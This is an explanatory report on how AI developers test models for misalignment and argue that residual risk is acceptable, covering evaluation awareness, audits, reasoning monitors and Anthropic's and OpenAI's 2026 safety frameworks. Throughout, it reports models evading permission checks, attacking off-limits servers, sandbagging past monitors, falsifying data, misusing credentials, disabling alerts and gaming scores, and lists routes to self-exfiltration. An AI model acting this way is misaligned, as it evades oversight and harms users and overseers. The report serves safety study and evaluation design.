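Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a joint paper from October 2026 in which Microsoft and Nvidia warned that a company running an open-weight model may have to supply the controls a provider would otherwise handle. They recommended input filters, checks on outputs, access limits and human oversight. They also recommended checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published, because testing a model's behaviour can't establish where it came from. These measures help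 an honest company control its own users, but they don't restrict a criminal who has a private copy.

Running and retraining the largest models still takes expensive hardware and skill. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Some open-weight models are also close to the best closed ones in dangerous subjects. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical biology knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

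### Safeguards built into the weights

Researchers have also tried to make the model itself less useful for harm. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and users can't recover it later. Tse and colleagues cite three studies from 2025, including *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues, as evidence that models trained this way resist harmful retraining far better than models with safeguards added afterwards. The filtering didn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

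Filtering training data has limits. A user can put the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for documents, and the model may then be able to use that information. Researchers also don't know which training material produces which capability. That gap in knowledge is likely to be a bigger obstacle in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model learns much of what it needs to attack software from ordinary programming material.

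Methods applied after the main training have done worse. "Unlearning" is supposed to delete dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that a little further training can bring it back. Other researchers have tried to store selected capabilities in separate parts of the model, which the developer can leave out of the published version, but they have shown this only on a small scale.

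Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore test what a skilled attacker could turn the model into, as well as how it behaves with its safeguards intact. Tse and colleagues want the developer itself to retrain the model for harmful purposes and measure the result. They would also set the threshold for a dangerous capability lower than for a closed model, because few other protections remain. Even this test may underestimate the danger. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)*, researchers still lack a rigorous way to estimate the worst that tampering could produce.

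A developer can also release an open-weight model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework with Tse's Concordia AI, did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through a service, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. During the first two stages, Z.AI could still have added a filter or stopped the release.

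## Testing whether the model behaves as intended

Filters and account checks deal with people who want to misuse a model, but they do little to stop a model from breaking into a system on its own initiative during an ordinary task. To judge that risk, a developer needs evidence about the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice.

Evidence that a model behaves as intended is harder to get than evidence of what it can do. Developers can prove that a model can write exploits by getting it to write one that works, but even a hundred well-behaved answers don't prove that it would behave well in a different situation or when it detects no monitoring. Every method developers use can produce a false pass, in which an unsafe model looks safe.

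### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, testers put the model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish its task, then count how often it breaks the rule. They look for deception (such as claiming to have run a check that the model skipped), sabotage (doing bad work on purpose), and actions that go beyond what the user allowed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several such tests.

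| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model has just refused permission for a command | Retrying the command or getting around the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" error | Working around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| A hacking exercise is extremely hard, and the answer is also on an off-limits server (a honeypot) | Attacking the off-limits server | 55.4% | 0% |
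| A message board contains improper instructions | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Unintended results, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI ran the first three tests without its production safeguards, so they measure the model alone. It built the first two after it finished training Astra, so they can't have been part of the training.

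The improvement over Sol is large, but zero failures in testing doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 1,000 clean runs rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The hypothetical developer's model performs ten million tasks a day, so a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean runs on tests that resemble the real work.

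The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a fairly small change in the situation can greatly change how a model behaves. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, including attacks on outside open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI's honeypot test also combined a very hard problem with a forbidden shortcut, but Astra never took the shortcut there, so a developer that had run only that test would have missed this behaviour.

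The result would be less alarming if Astra attacked only because it had worked out that AISI's environment was simulated. Astra often considered this possibility, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the environment. AISI has begun further experiments to find out whether this was why Astra attacked.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and it can make a clean result nearly uninformative. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it fails 2% of all tests. If it recognised half the tests, it failed 4% of the others. If it recognised 95%, it failed 40% of the others, and that 40% may be closer to its failure rate in real use, where it has no test to recognise.

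Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, faced this problem with Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning 50.6% of the time. Apollo also had only three days. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another frontier model for this reason.

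Models' awareness of being tested can grow without anyone intending it. In a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. If misbehaviour fell over such a run, the developer couldn't tell how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that awareness increases with each generation, because newer models detect inconsistent tool responses and invented data that older ones missed. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

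The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, telling the model that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports that researchers in India tested ten mostly older models on everyday dilemmas, telling them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. The models followed a rule more often when told they might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

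OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to barriers in the second test in the table with how they responded to similar barriers in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points, even though they mentioned being evaluated far more often there. The results depended on which test the models thought they were taking. Those that guessed correctly respected the warning 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning itself for the attack. The match between test cases and real ones was approximate, and six models is a small sample, but the study suggests that awareness of being tested can make models behave worse in a test than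 in real use, as well as better.

Developers make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them, often by building the tests from real conversations. They also measure how often the model mentions being tested, and OpenAI suggests treating results with a lot of such reasoning like results from a test the model saw in training. Counting mentions can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5, whose awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites another approach by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity so that it behaved more as it would in ordinary use.

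### Reviewing the training data and rewards

A developer can also examine what its training taught the model. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt. If the grader gives full marks to a program that cheats to pass the checks, the model learns to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking.

A review can find the cause of a fault, which a behavioural test usually can't. According to Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, the company found reward hacking in programming tasks when it evaluated partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, and partly fixed it by adjusting the training. But a review can't establish what a model learned from its data. The essay cites several studies in which standard training methods produced models that tried to undermine human control.

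Reviewers wrongly approve flawed sets of training tasks mostly because there are too many tasks to read. Suppose a developer has a million tasks and 0.1% of them have a grader that rewards cheating. A reviewer who reads 500 tasks at random has about a 61% chance of seeing none of the 1,000 bad ones. The model practises on all million tasks, and training reinforces cheating wherever a grader rewards it. A better review therefore includes AI agents that try to exploit each grader before training begins.

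According to The Indian Express, OpenAI proposed practices for this stage in September 2026. Developers should have both AI agents and people check the training data, and should set graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. They should track whether models recognise tests, and stop if this recognition reaches a threshold set in advance. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to produce it regardless of what it does.

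### Audits with a planted fault

In an audit, investigators search a model for faults without knowing what they are looking for. This can uncover problems that fixed tests miss, but when an audit finds nothing, the auditors may have overlooked a fault. Researchers therefore test auditors' skill by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training rewarded it, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without being told what was wrong, and three found the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a later exercise in which auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging.

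Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours and had an AI investigator look for them. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They then trained the models not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

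The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used a helper model to write many varied openings for a text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format, where its training to conceal was weaker. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were fairly easy to audit, but those that had learned it from example conversations, with the stronger training against confessing, were much harder. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded with this second group only 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

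A developer can use such figures to decide how much a clean audit should reassure it. Suppose it puts the chance that its model has a hidden fault at 20%. If its auditors find 58% of faults and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 9.5%. If they find only 22%, the chance is still above 16%. The detection rate for a real model is unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. On the other hand, a stronger investigator would presumably do better than Haiku. The most tempting mistake is to test the auditors on planted faults that are easy to find and assume that the same success rate holds for the real model.

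OpenAI gave AI agents a lot of computing power to audit models for failures. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина's report on the same announcement, adds that these findings don't show how often the problems occur in real use.

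### Reading the model's internals

Interpretability is the study of the numbers a model computes. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks them down into features that people can label, such as "criticism of government". Evidence from interpretability doesn't rely on what the model writes, and it can help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate violation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity at the time indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. Someone who saw only a record of the actions might have attributed them to carelessness.

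In *AuditBench*, one group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder whose features pointed to AI policy, and in 15 of 16 with two tools that only varied the prompts. On average, the interpretability tools raised the investigator's success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

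Interpreting the features is part of the difficulty. For a model that cheated by writing the expected answers straight into its programs, the tool correctly picked out features about programming contests, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the fault. Another tool altered the model's internal state to make it more honest, but the altered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, which cut its success rate to 22.3%.

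A suspicious feature is therefore a good reason to look further, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model behaves as intended. The tool may be unable to identify the relevant feature, or people may not recognise it. A developer can reduce this risk by testing its interpretability tools on planted faults of the kind it is worried about.

### The model's written reasoning

Developers use other AI systems to monitor a model's written chain of thought, because it can reveal intent. If a model does poorly on a safety research task, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the skill or held back on purpose.

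Researchers have long known that this evidence might not last. Gizmodo cites a 2025 paper, co-written by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. In early 2026, this method still looked fairly reliable. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 models and found that they could not reliably control their reasoning even when told to.

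Six months later, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than Sol's. Most of the difference arose because Astra's reasoning is shorter, sometimes almost empty, and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, much of the gap closed, but it remained in some tests. Astra can also do more without writing anything down, and it is far better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like.

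OpenAI then instructed Astra to avoid detection, and it sometimes succeeded. It could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught much more of its sabotage. These tests measure how well Astra can evade detection when told to, and don't show that it would try to without being told.

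The cause is still uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of Astra's reasoning, and it doubts that the model's architecture explains the increase in control. Fortune (2026) reports that the architecture uses looped Transformers, which let a model do more of its processing without writing it out. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

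Pachocki said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI released Astra anyway because its behavioural results were better than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model beyond reading its reasoning. The company also said it won't accept a further decline past a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not say where the limit is.

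A weakness in OpenAI's argument for release is that some of its behavioural evidence also depends on the model's written reasoning. This includes the count of how often a model recognises a test and the replay of real tasks described below, where a monitor judged misbehaviour partly from what the model wrote. A model that writes less may be flagged less often without behaving any better. The honeypot test is less affected, because an attack on a server leaves traces whatever the model writes.

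### Records of real use

Records of real use show how a model behaves outside artificial situations, and they include requests and accidents that nobody would have thought to test. For example, one of OpenAI's agents switched off security alerts after its user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had interpreted the instruction as covering the monitoring notifications.

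However, records of real use exist only after people have started using a new model. OpenAI partly addresses this by replaying old tasks. For Astra, it took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models in Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the severity of any misbehaviour.

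Astra received 34 flags for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and Sol received 73. In one case, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking. Although the total fell by about half, flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. Even Astra's lower rate, 0.063%, would amount to about 6,300 such actions a day for the hypothetical developer if its customers' tasks resembled those of OpenAI's staff.

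The replay was realistic but not perfect. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original records.

A test on real records can wrongly pass a model if the monitor misses misbehavior or if the new users differ from the old ones. A developer can check the monitor against known cases of misbehavior. In July 2026 OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved, using a new monitoring system. It caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything the new system missed to be low severity.

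### Repairing the faults that tests find

Once a developer can measure a fault, AI may be able to do much of the work of fixing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They kept trying for up to 48 hours.

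The score combined three to five public tests of the same fault. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, so a method that completely fixed the fault on two tests but left a third unchanged would score zero. They hid one further test from the agents. On that test, the agents' best method improved on the untreated model for all ten faults, and it also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

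For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas.

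The most relevant experiment for a frontier developer used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The repair took about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But the score covered only the ten faults under study, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive much more reinforcement learning.

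Monitors also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they had built training data that imitated the test or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to hide it. The results support having agents work on faults that have good tests, but agents can't work on faults that nobody has learned to measure.

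### Which tests to run, and when

*Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a model at several points in training with many methods at once. If the developer finds a warning sign, it looks for the cause, goes back to a version from before the fault, changes the training and tries again. OpenAI's rules for Astra added tests that the model had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use. These two approaches and the evidence above suggest the following order.

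| Point in the work | What to run | What should block the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Review of data and graders; agents that try to exploit each grader | A grader that rewards cheating or scores the model's reasoning |
| At fixed intervals during training | Short behavioural tests; measures of test recognition and of how readable the reasoning is | Any measure passing a limit set before the run |
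| Before internal use | All behavioural tests, including new ones; audits; interpretability; replay of past tasks | An unexplained attempt to disable monitoring, copy weights or attack an outside system; auditors missing planted faults |
| Restricted internal use | Monitoring of every action, with people reading a sample | A severe action that the tests had not predicted |
| Before release | Newly written tests; tests by outside evaluators | Any of the above, or an evaluator unable to reach a conclusion |

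The developer should set the limits before it sees the results, because a team that has just finished an expensive run will find reasons to accept a borderline score. A high rate of test recognition should block the next step even if the model's behaviour looks perfect, because the developer then doesn't know how the model behaves outside tests. Before its largest runs, the developer can do a smaller one. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its biggest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour. Blocking results sometimes change plans, as when OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Results that don't block the next step are still used in the safety case, the developer's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

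Training a model on examples like a failed test until it passes may remove the symptom and leave the cause. Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence, even if the test's text never enters the training data. Suppose a test catches a misaligned model 90% of the time, and the developer retrains and retests ten times without fixing the real problem. If each attempt is independent, the model has a 65% chance of passing at least once. If it had to pass six independent tests of the same quality each time, the chance would be about one in 100,000. Real tests are never fully independent, so the benefit would be smaller. Anthropic makes the same point less precisely, suggesting that a developer with many good and varied methods might repeat the cycle thousands of times, while one with two or three could go wrong within a few.

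The developer can divide its tests into three sets to keep them from being trained on. Training staff use the first set freely and expect it to become less useful over time. A separate team uses the second set to decide whether to block a model. It keeps this set on systems that the training staff and their AI agents can't open, and reports only whether the model passed. Chen and colleagues protected their hidden tests similarly, using the operating system to restrict access instead of trusting the agents not to look. The testing team writes the third set after training ends and uses it once.

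Before every run, the developer should also search its training data for text from all three sets and for conversations in which staff discussed the tests. It should log each use of the second set so that anyone reading a passing score can see how many attempts came before it.

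## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Even after a model passes its tests, someone has to explain why the remaining risk of using it is acceptable, given the test results, the security and the misuse safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety-critical industries relied on such arguments long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, so the developer or a regulator first has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

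### How a developer builds the case

A safety case starts with one top claim. The invented developer might claim that, over the next three months, its cyber model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to more than $1 billion of damage while customers use it through the company's own service to write and repair software. The developer specifies the model, the use and the setting because the evidence applies only to them. If it retrains the model or gives it a new tool, it has to check which parts of the argument still hold.

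The developer breaks the top claim into narrower claims, each with its own evidence. If the narrower claims are all true, the top claim should be true too. The developer also lists the doubts that could defeat each narrower claim.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely attacks systems outside its task | Behavioural tests; replays of past tasks | The model recognised the tests |
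| Customers can't get working attacks from it | A bounty for jailbreaks; trials with staff posing as abusive customers | A new jailbreak spreads faster than the developer can repair it |
| Monitoring stops an attack before it does much damage | Attacks staged by the developer's own staff | Some traffic never passes through the monitor |
| Nobody steals the weights | Inventory of copies; trial thefts of a harmless file | Somebody made a copy that isn't in the inventory |

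Some doubts are about whether a claim is true, such as those raised by the discovery of an unrecorded copy of the weights. Others are about the evidence, which may be unreliable or may come from tests that don't resemble the model's work. The harm could also happen in a way that none of the four claims covers, even if all of them are true. The developer can respond by collecting more evidence, adding a safeguard or making a weaker claim. If it can do none of these, it should record the doubt next to the conclusion, where the people making the decision will see it.

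### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four types. In an inability argument, the developer shows that the model can't cause the harm at all. In a control argument, it shows that measures outside the model would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but argues that it won't. In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers it already trusts, which have judged the new system safe.

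Inability is usually the easiest of these to check. A model that can't write a working exploit won't break into a hospital with one, whatever its aims. But the argument no longer holds once the model learns the skill, as the invented developer's model already has. It also weakens before then, because the evidence for inability is that skilled people tried to make the model succeed and couldn't, which sandbagging or poor tools could also explain.

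Developers can fall back on the narrower argument that the model could take a harmful action, but not without someone noticing. This argument depends on models continuing to reveal their plans. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could sometimes deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing, which suggests that the narrower argument is weakening too.

Trustworthiness arguments rest on the alignment tests, audits and records of use that developers already collect, and this evidence can make an unsafe model look safe. Developers may need to defer to AI advisers once people can no longer follow the evidence themselves. But they would first need a trustworthiness argument for the advisers, and advisers trained in much the same way as the new model might share its faults and fail to report them.

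Clymer and colleagues also recommend that reviewers read a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is too dangerous, alongside the safety case. This is a sensible correction, because the company that writes the safety case hopes to use the model.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic has published arguments of this sort since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much longer and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its section on misalignment comes closest to a full safety case.

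#### What the argument covers

The misalignment section mainly covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so the argument has to cover what a model might do inside the company as well as what customers might experience.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic counts a model's computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count.

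Anthropic then names eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe. A model could do poor safety research in general, or undermine particular safety projects. It could plant hidden flaws in code or poison the training data of later models. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

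#### How the parts combine

Anthropic divides misalignment into known and unknown kinds, and divides the unknown kind into pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Pervasive misalignment would appear across so many situations that testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment would appear in few enough that testing could miss it. For each category, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that nothing prevents.

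The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Misalignment | Chance it exists | Chance of catastrophe if nothing prevents it | Share not prevented | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 2% | 20% | 0.04% |

The total is 0.1%. If the models are good at hiding what they do, monitoring might prevent nothing, which would raise the total to 0.4%. Tests would also be less likely to have found pervasive misalignment, and if the chance that it exists is really 5%, the total rises to 0.8%. One wrong assumption, that the models are bad at hiding what they do, would then have multiplied the risk by eight, because several of the numbers depend on it.

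#### The eight claims

That assumption is Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence is that the models do badly on tests of whether they can reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in these tests. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

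Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and Anthropic gives four reasons for it: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. Anthropic says each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness. They may well share one, because if models can recognise tests, both the clean records of earlier models and the current assessment are less reassuring. Anthropic thinks test recognition only partially undermines the assessment. thezvi thinks it matters much more if the model really is dangerously misaligned.

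Anthropic is less confident in Claim 4, that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low, and supports it largely with its past experience. thezvi objects that the misalignment could depend on the model being confident that nobody is testing it, in which case good behaviour in tests would not be reassuring.

Claims 5 and 6 concern what would happen after a model misbehaved. Anthropic monitors internal use, isolates models during training and evaluations, blocks some actions automatically and reviews changes to its code. It thinks these measures would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, partly because a model would have to take repeated steps towards a catastrophe and would be caught at least once. Anthropic calls prevention only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive misalignment. Even that seems generous to thezvi, since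 such misalignment would already have escaped detection.

Claim 7 is that the eight routes are a sufficient basis for the argument. Recent accidents count against it. thezvi reads the OpenAI incidents that led to the Hugging Face break-in as mostly incidental damage by models pursuing their tasks, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, rather than the kind of deliberate plan Anthropic's list describes. A developer can rule out every item on a list and still be surprised by something that isn't on it. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

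#### The rating and the gaps

Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a rating of "very low", the same as in February, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. It later attributed this to the disclosure of incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The more cautious rating seems right, and Claim 8 arguably required it anyway, since the total risk can't be lower than any of its parts.

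The incidents are direct evidence of how well monitoring works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 records found three of the incidents. It missed a set of records containing the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

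That last result is fairly reassuring about the past, but it is weaker evidence about whether the company would notice the next incident in time to stop it. Monitoring of everyday internal use may be better than the monitoring of these evaluations was, but Anthropic has to support that claim with evidence from internal use.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each limitation could defeat at least one of the main claims. thezvi complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes an objection without changing its conclusion. The higher rating partly answers this complaint, but readers can't tell how much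 each limitation contributed to it.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the argument, with access to internal documents. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the model described the report as mostly candid but wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed, that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. This is a small step towards a deference argument, but the model was also the subject of the assessment, so its review can hardly settle the matter.

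The most instructive gap is in the section on biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with such weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used. According to the Russian-language account, a setting intended only for employees had switched off blocking and logging, so no monitoring system had access to the traffic. Anthropic later searched the raw conversations, marked 1,197 as suspicious and found no clear malicious use.

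The February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so its argument about the classifiers could be sound for all the traffic Anthropic had in mind and still leave out millions of conversations. Anthropic reasonably concluded that other problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. A developer can look for this kind of error by sending harmless marked requests through every route to its models and checking that each one reaches the filters and the logs.

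### OpenAI's outline for training runs

OpenAI published its first guidelines for frontier training on 29 September 2026. It described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and said it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody could foresee. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment.

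Much of the outline is a list of practices. Besides the checks on training data and graders, OpenAI wants developers to use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own isolated test environments, and to close the gaps they find. It also says developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause a training run before a misaligned action causes harm.

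OpenAI also sets out how people should make the decision. thezvi lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist among those who must approve a run. Staff write down their dissents beforehand in a "pre-mortem" describing how the run might go wrong. The developer describes the remaining risks, and after an incident it investigates the cause and publishes what it learned.

Anthropic's report and OpenAI's outline have complementary weaknesses. Anthropic commits to a conclusion, so critics can attack the steps leading to it, but much of the evidence concerns models already in use. OpenAI addresses the period before and during training, when a developer can still avoid a problem easily, and gives named officials the power to refuse. But a team could follow every practice on OpenAI's list without anyone stating how much risk remains or why that amount is acceptable. thezvi considers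 the full list far better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted misaligned action as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would give the developer many more warnings to learn from.

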